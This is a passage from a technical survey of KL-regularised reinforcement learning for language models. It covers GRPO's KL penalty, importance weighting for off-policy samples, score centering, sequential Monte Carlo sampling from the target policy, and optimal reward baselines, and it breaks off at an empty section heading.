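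The missing terms also change where training ends. In the same example, with a reward of 1 for aa and $\beta = 0.5$, training with the local gradient settles on a policy whose first token is a 85% of the time, compared with 81% for the target policy. The local gradient treats the prefix a as worth its expected reward, 0.881. The soft Bellman equation gives 0.717, because it deducts the penalty on the second token. The loss in $J$ is only 0.004, but the first token here can influence only one later token. The omission is harmless if the later penalties do not depend on the current choice.

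### Adding the later log-ratios to GRPO

Software that puts $k_1$ in the reward and adds up each token's future rewards already includes the later terms. GRPO does not, because it adds a $k_3$ loss at each token. Yao and colleagues derive the complete gradient for a general class of token penalties. Their method, FRPO, adds the missing terms to GRPO's advantage $A$, the response's reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The weight on the score of token $t$ becomes

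$$A - \beta\sum_{s\ge t}\ell_s.$$

Their general formula also gives a correct way to use $k_3$, in which each token's coefficient is its own log-ratio plus the sum of the $k_3$ estimates for all later tokens. Here $k_3$ is used to estimate the KL of later tokens, as Schulman proposed, and is not differentiated. Yao and colleagues still prefer log-ratios throughout. Because $k_3$ is never negative, early tokens in a long response would all receive large penalties, whichever tokens were sampled. These penalties add noise to the gradient but do not bias its average.

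Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it matters whether the penalty is subtracted from the reward before or after normalisation. If it is subtracted before, and all the responses in a group are correct, they differ only in their log-ratios. Normalisation then scales these differences up to a standard deviation of 1, so the signal is the same for $\beta = 0.001$ as for $\beta = 1$. In the experiments of Yao and colleagues, all runs that used this order collapsed.

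Their theoretical argument for adding the penalty after normalisation is less decisive. They show that with right-or-wrong rewards and a success rate $p$, GRPO's average gradient is that of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, or the gradient of $p$ divided by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Penalising the reward before normalisation distorts this objective, but if the group is large, it only rescales $\nabla J$ for each prompt and keeps its direction. Adding the penalty afterwards changes the balance between reward and penalty, because normalisation then magnifies only the reward. In terms of $J$, the penalty's weight becomes $\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is half of $\beta$ on a prompt the model solves half the time and about a tenth of $\beta$ on one it solves 1% of the time. FRPO therefore has the right gradient for its own objective, which penalises hard prompts less than $J$ does.

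### A bug or a design choice?

Researchers agree on the mathematics of the $k_3$ loss but disagree about how to interpret it. Tang and Munos call implementations that use this loss a "bug", because they apply a different penalty from the one the programmers intended. Zhang and colleagues treat the direction of the KL divergence as one of several design choices. They derive losses for both directions, and in their experiments neither was better on every mathematics test.

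For GRPO, "bug" seems the fairer description, because its objective contains an estimate of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and the argument for $k_3$ was that it is an unbiased estimator of this quantity. Zhang and colleagues also criticise GRPO's penalty for omitting the importance weight $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the responses. Adding this weight fixes the error that Tang and Munos describe, because its derivative supplies the missing score-function part even when the two policies are identical and the weight equals 1.

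When the intended objective is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, a $k_3$ loss optimises it exactly for single actions, but Tang and Munos point out that applying the loss at each token does not do so for text. Each next-token term is a KL in this direction, but the prefixes still come from $\pi$, while $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ averages over prefixes from the reference model. The result is not the gradient of any standard divergence between responses. Computing $k_3$ once for the complete response would fix this, but the ratio $u$ would then be the product of all the token ratios, which can be enormous.

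A simpler method is to draw responses from the reference model and add $-\beta\log\pi(y|x)$ to the loss, which is ordinary maximum-likelihood training. Because the sampling distribution does not depend on $\theta$, the path-wise part is the whole gradient, and summing the next-token gradients gives all of it. Zhang and colleagues use this form with $\pi_{\text{old}}$ as the reference model.

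## Which model should the training samples come from?

A batch of responses estimates an average under the model that generated them. The gradient of $J$ is an average under the current policy, $Z(x)$ is an average under the reference model, and imitating the target policy $\pi^*$ requires an average under $\pi^*$. If the responses come from a different model, the estimate is biased unless the responses are reweighted or the loss is changed.

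| Source of the responses | Unbiased estimate without reweighting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | Gradient of $J$ | Every update needs new responses, and rare good ones seldom appear |
| Reference model | $Z(x)$ | A few responses carry most of the weight |
| Older copy of the policy | Gradient of $J$ at the older copy's parameters | Correction weights multiply along the response |
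| Target policy | Gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$ | Exact samples are hard to obtain |

### The current policy

A policy that trains on its own responses needs new ones for every update. It also learns only from responses it already generates, because a response's share of the gradient is proportional to its probability.

Suppose that in the three-response example, with $\beta = 0.2$, the policy's probabilities are now (0.7, 0.2999, 0.0001), so it almost never produces C. The target policy gives C a probability of 0.426. Maximising $J$ means minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, and the derivative that pushes C's logit up is only 0.0009. If we instead minimised $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$, by imitating responses sampled from the target policy, the derivative would be 0.426, more than 400 times as large.

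### Weighted imitation of the reference model

One can imitate the target policy without sampling from it, by reweighting responses from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[\log\pi(y|x)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\,\log\pi(y|x)\Big].$$

Maximising this average minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$. *RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a training method, which is supervised fine-tuning with a weight on each response. The responses can all be generated before training. The weights are never negative. Du and colleagues consider this important for stability, because a negative weight rewards the model for lowering a log-probability, which can fall without limit.

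The method can only imitate what is in the data. If the data contain A and B but not C, the weighted loss gives the policy (0.451, 0.549, 0), whereas the pairwise losses discussed earlier leave C's probability undetermined. When C does appear, it gets 148 times the weight of A, so the effective sample size is small.

An error in the normaliser $Z(x)$ multiplies all the weights for a prompt by the same factor, so it changes how much the prompt counts but not which policy is best for that prompt. This is no longer true if the estimate of $Z(x)$ depends on the response that it normalises. For example, if we draw four responses per prompt and divide each weight by the sum of the four weights, the best-fitting policy gives C a probability of 3.8%, the average weight on C that we calculated earlier for groups of four.

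Du and colleagues normalise across a batch of $B$ prompts with one response each:

$$\hat Z(x_i) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{r(x_i,y_j)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j|x_i).$$

The factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j|x_i)$ belongs in a sum over all possible responses, but not in an average over responses already sampled from the reference model. The paper justifies including it in the average by assuming that the batch covers the space of responses uniformly. But the response to one prompt is usually a very improbable answer to another, so the term with $j = i$ can dominate the sum. The reward then cancels, and the weight becomes $B/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x_i)$. With such weights, the policy in the example would learn to give A, B and C a third of the time each, whatever their rewards.

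This is an extreme case, but the weights depend too little on the reward whenever a response contributes much of its own normaliser. The training responses also came from an existing preference dataset instead of the reference model. The trained models scored 7.16% higher on average than DPO on helpfulness and harmlessness. This suggests that the weighting is useful, but it is weak evidence that the models approached $\pi^*$.

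### Importance weights for an older sampler

Large training systems generate responses and update the model at the same time, so by the time a response arrives, the policy has usually moved on. Multiplying and dividing by the probabilities of the sampler $\pi_{\text{samp}}$ gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{samp}}}\big[w(y)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y|x)\big],\qquad w(y) = \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{samp}}(y|x)} = \prod_t \rho_t,$$

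where $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for token $t$. This is importance sampling. It is unbiased if the sampler gives some probability to every response the policy can write.

Multiplying the ratios $\rho_t$ makes the weights vary widely across long responses. Suppose each $\rho_t$ typically differs from 1 by 5%, independently of the others. After 1,000 tokens, the average weight is still 1, but the median is about 0.29, and 100 responses have an effective sample size of about eight.

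Most software therefore multiplies the score of each token by its own $\rho_t$ and ignores the rest of the product. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye et al., 2026) explains that this corrects the choice of the next token, but the tokens before and after it still follow the sampler's distribution. In the two-token example, only aa earns a reward. If the sampler picks tokens uniformly at random and the current policy follows a first a with another a 90% of the time, starting with a earns an average reward of 0.9 under the policy but 0.5 under the sampler. Token-level weights then give a derivative of 0.125 for the first a, when the correct value is 0.225.

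Even single-token ratios can be large, so most methods limit them too. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) replaces $\rho_t$ with $\min(\rho_t, C)$ for a fixed cap $C$, and IcePop drops any token whose ratio is outside a fixed interval. PPO ignores a token with positive advantage once its ratio rises above a bound such as 1.2, and a token with negative advantage once its ratio falls below a bound such as 0.8.

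The next table shows the bias from capping the weights. The responses come from the reference model (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), and the current policy is the mixture (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), so the weights are 0.56, 3.3 and 20. Each entry is the average gradient of the mean reward with respect to one logit. The last two rows use score centering, which we explain below.

| Update | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
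| Full importance weights (correct) | −0.175 | 0.045 | 0.130 |
| No weights | −0.028 | 0.029 | −0.001 |
| Weights capped at 2 | −0.055 | 0.057 | −0.002 |
| No weights, score centering | −0.050 | 0.040 | 0.009 |
| Weights capped at 2, score centering | −0.063 | 0.059 | 0.005 |

With a cap of 2, training makes C slightly less likely, although C has the highest reward. The cap also reduces the standard deviation of a single-draw estimate of the derivative for C's logit from 1.60 to 0.17. Subtracting the policy's mean reward, 0.35, from each reward as a baseline before applying the capped weights would change this derivative from −0.002 to 0.040. With exact weights, a baseline affects only the noise, but with capped weights it also changes the direction of the update.

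### Regression without the likelihood ratio

A KL penalty needs importance weights as well. When the sampler is also the reference model, Zhang and colleagues use the loss $-wr + \beta(w\log w - w)$. Its derivative is $w\,(\beta\log w - r)\,\nabla\log\pi$. The average of $w\,\nabla\log\pi$ under the sampler is zero, so we can add any intercept $c(x)$ inside the bracket:

$$-\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{samp}}}\big[w(y)\,D(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big],\qquad D(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{samp}}(y|x)} - r(x,y) + c(x).$$

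$D$ is the residual from log-ratio regression, and the gradient of that regression is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{samp}}}[D\,\nabla\log\pi]$. Zhang points out that the two gradients differ only by the likelihood ratio $w$. The regression contains the logarithm of the ratio but never multiplies by the ratio, so it avoids the exploding weights.

With the correct intercept, $D$ is zero for every response at $\pi^*$, so both methods have the same solution if the model can represent $\pi^*$. Otherwise their solutions can differ. Suppose a limited model can vary only the probability of C and must keep A ten times as likely as B, as in the reference model. Maximising $J$ then gives C a probability of 54%. Regression on reference responses, with the correct intercept, gives 64%, and weighted imitation gives 43%. The objective $J$ is 0.201, 0.197 and 0.195 respectively, so using the wrong loss reduces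 $J$ only slightly here, though the policies are quite different.

### AGRO and the wrong penalty

*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents AGRO, which is log-ratio regression with a profiled intercept. AGRO minimises the variance of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses from any sampler that gives every possible response a nonzero probability.

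A natural but incorrect way to reuse old data is to apply the usual policy gradient to the old responses, with a leave-one-out baseline, and subtract $\beta\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. In a small tabular problem with responses sampled from the reference model, this method generally didn't converge to $\pi^*$, while AGRO did.

In the running example, the incorrect method's average reward term is (−0.050, 0.040, 0.009), whatever the current policy is. With $\beta = 0.2$, the KL penalty balances this term at about (0.724, 0.237, 0.039), so C gets a probability of 4% instead of 43%. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty is too weak to balance it anywhere, and the policy drifts towards always answering B, although the target policy almost always answers C. This happens because B appears nine times as often as C in the data, even though C has the higher reward. The method uses the correct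 KL penalty for $J$, but its reward term lacks importance weights. AGRO keeps this reward term and replaces the penalty with one based on the squared log-ratio under the sampler, so that the two terms balance at $\pi^*$.

Tang and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems. When all the responses came from the fixed reference model, AGRO reached a higher peak than the KL-regularised policy gradient and stayed ahead of it. Training without a penalty crashed after more passes over the data. With an equal mix of fresh and replayed responses, AGRO and the KL-regularised policy gradient did not differ significantly, which fits the theory, since their gradients agree on fresh data. Tang and colleagues caution that AGRO can still become unstable when the data are far enough from the policy.

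### When two copies of the same model disagree

Even new responses can be off-policy. Training systems usually generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. The two programs load the same parameters but assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. One reason is that computers round after each operation, so the order of additions matters. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2.

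The mismatch is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. A rounding error can change which subnetworks the model selects. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. If the trainer gives the sampled token a probability $p$, and its log-odds for that token exceed the sampler's by $\varepsilon$, then the ratio of the two probabilities is

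$$\rho = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

In a mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning, $e^\varepsilon$ averaged 7.07, but its square averaged 9.2 million, so a very small number of tokens account for most of the variance. Mostly because of these tokens, the upper bound on the error of exact importance weights is more than twenty times the corresponding figure for no correction.

The formula also implies that a fixed cap on the ratio mainly affects tokens with low $p$. Suppose $e^\varepsilon = 5$. A token with $p = 0.1$ has a ratio of 4.6, and one with $p = 0.99$ has a ratio of only 1.04. A cap of 2 truncates the first ratio but not the second, although the programs differ by the same $\varepsilon$ on both tokens. Yu and colleagues found that the distribution of $\varepsilon$ hardly varied with $p$, so they limited $\varepsilon$ instead, which amounts to capping the ratio at $1+\lambda(1-p)$.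 Their method had the highest average score on five mathematics benchmarks for each of three mixture-of-experts models.

### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin argue that the main danger is a systematic bias, which they call drift. Suppose every response gets a reward of 1. There is nothing to learn, and with fresh responses the average gradient is zero. If the tokens come from a slightly different model, however, the average score $\bar s = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{samp}}}[\nabla\log\pi]$ is not zero. In general, the update at a prefix is

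$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{samp}}}[r\,\nabla\log\pi] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{samp}}}[r]\;\bar s + \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{samp}}}(r,\nabla\log\pi).$$

The covariance contains all the information about which tokens lead to high rewards. The first term, the drift, trains the policy to imitate the sampler when rewards are positive. This would be harmless if the sampler were a fixed model, but it is a distorted copy of the policy. After each update, the system copies the policy's new parameters to the sampler and distorts them again, so the errors accumulate.

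Subtracting the group's mean reward does not remove the drift, because the expected reward varies between prefixes. In the two-token example with a random sampler, the mean reward is 0.25 overall, 0.5 when the first token is *a*, and 0 when it is *b*. With the mean subtracted, the drift pulls the policy towards the sampler after *a* and pushes it away after *b*.

Score centering subtracts $\bar s$ from the score of each sampled token, which cancels the drift exactly without an importance weight or a value network. In classical reinforcement learning, $\bar s$ is usually impossible to compute, but for text it is a sum over the vocabulary. To save memory, Marek and Ryabinin keep the sampler's probabilities for only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and approximate the others with the trainer's rescaled probabilities. In their tests, this approximation worked as well as the full distribution.

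Centering also works with capped weights if we subtract the average of the weighted score. In the table above, this changes C's derivative from slightly negative to slightly positive in both cases. The corrected values are still far below the true 0.130 because the covariance is taken under the sampler rather than the current policy.

The experiments used severe mismatch because milder mismatch takes longer to destabilise training. Marek and Ryabinin first added fixed random noise to the sampler's weights while training a 0.6-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number by arithmetic. TIS was stable at the lowest noise level, but collapsed after about 180 steps at the next level and after 40 at the highest. At the highest level, only score centering remained stable, either alone or with importance weights.

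They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics with increasingly coarse rounding in the sampler. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, uncorrected training was stable for 800 steps and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. When they also stored the model's attention cache in 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and TIS 51%. With 8-bit integers and a 4-bit integer cache, score centering reached 30%, TIS reached 12%, and no other method reached 5%.

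These results are good evidence that drift causes the collapse under heavy rounding, because removing it is enough to prevent the collapse. They are weaker evidence about ordinary training, where TIS did about as well and the mildest setting needed no correction. Drift may accumulate in longer runs, as Marek and Ryabinin expect, but their runs were too short to show it.

Stale data are a different problem. When the sampler received new parameters only every 64 steps, score centering worked better with capped or masked weights than alone. The three-response example suggests why. With one logit per response, the current policy's probabilities cancel from the centred score, so the average update stays at (−0.050, 0.040, 0.009) until the sampler is next refreshed, however far the policy has moved.

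Bai and colleagues therefore add a penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{samp}})$, at each prefix. For a single action without importance weights, this gives the update that Tang and colleagues found does not reach $\pi^*$. That matters less here, because the penalty is meant to keep each round of training close to the sampler, and the next round starts from a newer sampler. With capped weights, the method scored highest on all six agentic tasks they tried. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which models operate simulated apps, it improved on score centering by 14.3%. The gain over unpenalised score centering was largest in tasks where an action changes what the model sees next, so the sampler's estimate of a token's value becomes outdated faster.

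### Sampling from the target policy

With exact samples from $\pi^*$, training would be unweighted supervised learning. Rejection sampling can produce these samples by drawing responses from the reference model and accepting each with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. This is the test from the Bayesian interpretation, and in the example it accepts one response in 43. The acceptance rate can be far lower for text, because the test comes only after the model has written the complete response.

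Sequential Monte Carlo tests partial responses instead. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) adapt it to language models in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. The algorithm keeps $K$ partial responses and repeats two steps:

1. It extends each partial response by one token, drawn for example from the reference model.
2. It gives each one a weight and draws $K$ new partial responses from the old ones in proportion to the weights, so promising beginnings multiply and poor ones disappear.

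The weights come from a twist function $\psi(s)$, which estimates how good the completions of a prefix $s$ will be. If the reference model proposes the next token $w$, the weight is $\psi(sw)/\psi(s)$, except at the last token, where $e^{r/\beta}$ replaces the numerator. For a reward at the end of the response, the best twist function is $e^{V(s)/\beta}$, where $V$ is the soft value.

In the two-token example with $\beta = 0.5$, the best twists are 2.60 at the start, 4.19 after a and 1 after b. Half of the partial responses start with a and get a weight of 1.61 each, while those that start with b get 0.39. After resampling, about 81% start with a on average, as under the target policy. One can also use the twist to choose tokens, by sampling $w$ in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(w|s)\,\psi(sw)$. With the best twist, this is the same as sampling from the target policy.

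### Bounds on log Z

The same algorithm gives an unbiased estimate of the partition function $Z(x)$, even with a poor twist. The estimate is the average of the $K$ weights at each step, multiplied over all steps. By Jensen's inequality, its logarithm is too low on average. Zhao and colleagues also derive an upper bound by placing one exact sample from $\pi^*$ among the $K$ responses and making sure that at least one copy of it survives every resampling step. The logarithm of the estimate is then too high on average.

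In the three-response example, each response is a single action and there is no resampling, so $\beta$ times the lower bound is the average estimate of $V^*(x)$ we calculated earlier. The table adds the upper bound, also multiplied by $\beta = 0.2$.

| Responses (K) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.584 |
| 4 | 0.115 | 0.434 |
| 16 | 0.179 | 0.330 |
| 100 | 0.232 | 0.267 |
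| Exact value | 0.249 | 0.249 |

The gap between the bounds also limits the sampler's error. If we choose one of the $K$ responses with probability proportional to its weight, the KL divergences in both directions between the distribution of the chosen response and $\pi^*$ add up to at most the gap divided by $\beta$. For 100 responses, this bound is less than 0.18.

Zhao and colleagues tested the bounds on a small story-writing model. The target was stories that a classifier rates as toxic with more than 99% probability. Sampling directly from the reference model generally produced no such stories. Resampling with a learned twist eventually gave tight bounds, and using the twist to choose tokens gave them with far fewer responses. The upper bound still required an exact sample from the target, and getting one by rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws.

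With $\log Z$ known, one can measure the KL divergence between a trained policy and its target in both directions. Zhao and colleagues compared PPO, which minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ on the policy's own responses, with distributional policy gradient (DPG), which trains the policy to imitate samples from the target. One task used a milder toxicity target than the test above. In the other, infilling, the model writes 15 tokens that lead up to a given ten-token ending. Exact samples are easy to get for infilling, because the model can write 25 tokens and the last ten can be treated as the given ending.

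| Task | Method | KL(π‖π*) | KL(π*‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| Toxic stories | DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Infilling | PPO | 19.37 | 14.07 |
| Infilling | DPG | 13.27 | 4.90 |

On toxic stories, each method did better on the divergence it minimises. On infilling, DPG did better on both divergences, and PPO's large $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$ indicates that it missed many responses the target policy favours. PPO was not trained on the exact samples, so the comparison shows the value of having them more than that of either loss.

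Such samples usually take extra work to obtain. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the best twist is generally intractable, so developers design one by hand or train a network to approximate it. Zhu and Lu (2026) prove in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* that without guidance during generation, the worst-case amount of computation needed for sampling grows exponentially with the number of steps $T$. It grows only polynomially if the twist satisfies the Bellman equation at every prefix with an error of order $1/T$.

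The condition makes sense because relative errors multiply. An error of $1/T$ per step compounds to at most a factor of $e$, about 2.7, over the response, whereas an error of 1% per step over 1,000 steps can reach a factor of about 21,000. A twist this accurate nearly solves the soft Bellman equation, so sampling efficiently from the target policy requires solving the token-level dual almost exactly.

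## Which baselines and averaging methods reduce the noise?

Exact samples from the target policy are so hard to get that most training still uses responses from the current policy. These give an unbiased but noisy estimate of the gradient. Two standard techniques reduce the noise without changing the estimate's average. One subtracts a number, called the baseline, from the reward. The other replaces a sampled quantity with its exact average wherever that can be computed.

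### Why a baseline leaves the average unchanged

Write $f(y) = r(x,y) - \beta\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ for the penalised reward. The gradient of $J$ is the average of $f\,\nabla\log\pi$ under the policy. Now subtract a number $b$ that does not depend on the sampled response $y$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(f(y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big] = \nabla J - b\sum_y \nabla\pi(y|x) = \nabla J - b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y|x) = \nabla J.$$

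The probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The baseline may depend on the prompt and also on other responses to it, because those responses are independent of $y$ and we can hold them fixed while averaging over $y$. The same argument works token by token, with a baseline that depends on the prefix. It fails when the responses come from another model, because the average score under that model is usually not zero.

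### The baseline with the least variance

Add up the variances of all the components of the estimate. With $s = \nabla\log\pi(y|x)$, the total for one response is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2(f-b)^2\big] - \|\nabla J\|^2.$$

Only the first term depends on $b$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\|s\|^2 f(y)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\|s\|^2\big]},$$

and any other baseline adds $(b-b^*)^2\,\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2$ to the variance. The best baseline is therefore a weighted average of the penalised reward, and the responses that move the parameters most get the most weight. Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derive this formula for the KL-regularised objective. The version for plain rewards is much older.

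*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) instead calls the prompt's mean reward the optimal baseline. This common simplification is correct only if the squared score norm is uncorrelated with the reward. In the three-response example, suppose training starts from the reference model and each response has its own logit. The squared score norms are 0.018 for A, 1.64 for B and 1.80 for C, because the policy is already nearly certain of A. A therefore has little weight in the average that gives the optimal baseline, even though it makes up 90% of the draws. The optimal baseline is 0.504, close to the reward of B, while the mean reward is 0.055.

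The table shows the exact noise in a gradient averaged over four responses. The true gradient has a length of 0.064.

| Baseline | Value | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.113 |
| Reward of the most likely response | 0 | 0.113 |
| Mean of the other three rewards | varies | 0.105 |
| Exact mean reward | 0.055 | 0.101 |
| Weighted mean of the other three rewards | varies | 0.111 |
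| Best constant $b^*$ | 0.504 | 0.033 |

Using the best constant as the baseline gives about a ninth of the variance that the exact mean reward gives. However, estimating that constant from the other three responses works worse than using their plain mean reward. All three are A 73% of the time, and then the estimate is zero. If one of them is B or C, the estimate, which is a weighted mean, jumps almost all the way to that response's reward. Larger groups would reduce this problem, which is severe here because most responses are A.

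### Critics, greedy responses and groups

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the future reward from each prefix. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) notes that this baseline introduces no bias, because it depends only on the state, but that policy gradients do not strictly need it. The advantage of a critic is that its baseline can differ between prefixes. In the two-token example with a uniformly random policy, the second token does not affect the reward once the policy has written b, so an accurate critic gives that token a coefficient of zero. Using the overall mean reward of 0.25 as the baseline for the whole response instead multiplies the token's score by −0.25, which adds only noise.

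Critics are hard to train for language models. PPO usually mixes the critic's predictions into its estimate of future reward, so the critic's errors can bias the gradient as well as add noise.

Other methods avoid the second network. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes ReMax, which generates one extra response by picking the most likely token at every step and subtracts its reward from the sampled response's reward. This greedy response does not depend on the sampled one, so the gradient stays unbiased. If responses are scored only as right (1) or wrong (0), the baseline is also 0 or 1, which is a crude estimate for a prompt that the model solves 40% of the time. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) draws a group of $n$ responses and uses the mean reward of the other $n-1$ as the baseline for each one. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of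 the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods by training Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics. They define the noise-to-signal ratio as the variance of the gradient from one response divided by the squared length of the average gradient. The best-constant method weights the other responses in the group by squared score norm.

| Method | Noise-to-signal ratio | GSM8K accuracy | MATH-500 accuracy |
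|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (critic) | 17,400 | 81.1% | 69.4% |
| RLOO | 16,700 | 83.9% | 70.6% |
| ReMax | 16,300 | 82.4% | 70.8% |
| GRPO | 14,300 | 85.6% | 70.2% |
| Estimated best constant | 13,400 | 85.9% | 71.8% |

The estimated best constant reduced the ratio by about 20% compared with RLOO, roughly as much as drawing 25% more responses would. This is far less than the ninefold reduction in the three-response example. GRPO's ratio is not strictly comparable, because dividing by the standard deviation changes the gradient the method estimates.

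### What GRPO's mean and standard deviation do

Including a response in its own baseline breaks the independence that the proof requires, but the damage is small. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that

$$r_i - \bar r = \Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\big(r_i - \bar r_{-i}\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the whole group and $\bar r_{-i}$ is the mean of the others. To see this, write $n\bar r$ as $r_i + (n-1)\bar r_{-i}$. Every sample's gradient is therefore $1-1/n$ times the RLOO gradient, a factor of 0.5 for pairs and 0.94 for groups of 16. The direction is unchanged, and a higher learning rate makes up for the shorter step. If group sizes differ, however, prompts with smaller groups get slightly less weight.

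Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. Suppose $k$ of the $n$ responses are correct, and let $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ be the average scores of the correct and the wrong ones. Bay and Yearick show that the GRPO update for the prompt is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(n-k)}}{n}\,\big(\bar s_+-\bar s_-\big).$$

The factor in front is the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, which squares this factor, so prompts with few or many correct responses count for less. For very large groups, the division multiplies a prompt's weight by the factor $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ that we saw earlier, where $p$ is the prompt's success rate. This factor is 2.3 times as large for a success rate of 5% as for one of 50%.

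This effect is weaker in practice because real groups are smaller. With eight responses, the formula gives a factor of only 1.3. A group whose responses are all correct or all incorrect contributes nothing to the gradient, which happens to two in three groups of this size at a 5% success rate. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group needs 11 responses to reach 95% of the large-group gradient on a prompt with a 50% success rate, but 69 on a prompt with a 5% success rate. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, they find that 44% of groups of eight would contribute nothing, and that the division raises the very easy and very hard problems' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%.

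Whether this reweighting is desirable is a separate question from noise. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends it as a step size that adapts to each prompt. One of its experiments draws prompts in proportion to their estimated standard deviation. For large groups, this sampling cancels the division by the standard deviation on average, so all prompts regain equal weight while fewer groups are wasted. The division may hardly matter in short runs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports training a one-billion-parameter model for 80 steps on school mathematics. Dr. GRPO, which drops both the division and a length normalisation, reached 52.9% and 54.4% with two random seeds, compared with 52.6% for the standard method.

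### Weighting by length or by token

Computing the score norm of every response would take a lot of computation, so practical versions of the best baseline approximate the norm. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, assume that different tokens have nearly orthogonal scores of similar size. The squared norm is then proportional to the length of the response, and the baseline is a length-weighted mean reward. Their method, OPO, scored 68.5% on AIME 2024 and 50.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 68.0% and 50.2% for GRPO. These differences are small, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the baseline because OPO also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

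Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, found that the assumption about length fails in practice. Within a group, longer responses tended to have smaller score norms. They approximate the squared norm for each token by that of the gradient with respect to the logits,

$$\hat w_t = 1 - 2\pi(y_t|s_t) + \sum_w \pi(w|s_t)^2,$$

where $s_t$ is the prefix. This is close to zero when the model is confident of the token it picks, and it needs only probabilities that the model has already computed. At each position, the method weights the responses' rewards by the sum of $\hat w$ up to that position, so the baseline changes along the response. It minimises a tractable substitute for the variance, so "optimal" refers to that substitute.

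When Qwen3-8B-Base was trained with 16 responses per prompt, the token baseline peaked at 37.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 35.3% for OPO, 33.1% for a single weighted baseline per prompt, 31.4% for GRPO and 29.0% for RLOO. Training with the other baselines eventually collapsed, so these peaks mostly reflect how long each run stayed stable. The token baseline did about as well with four responses per prompt as with 32, which cut generated tokens by about two thirds.

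Both OPO and the token baseline include each response in its own weighted average, which is more of a problem than in GRPO. If response $i$ has weight $w_i$, its coefficient is multiplied by $1 - w_i/\sum_j w_j$. This factor differs between responses and can change the direction of the gradient. In an OPO group of eight where one response is three times as long as each of the others, the factor is 0.7 for the long response and 0.9 for the rest. The leave-one-out weights that Huang and colleagues use avoid this bias.

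### The optimal value as a baseline

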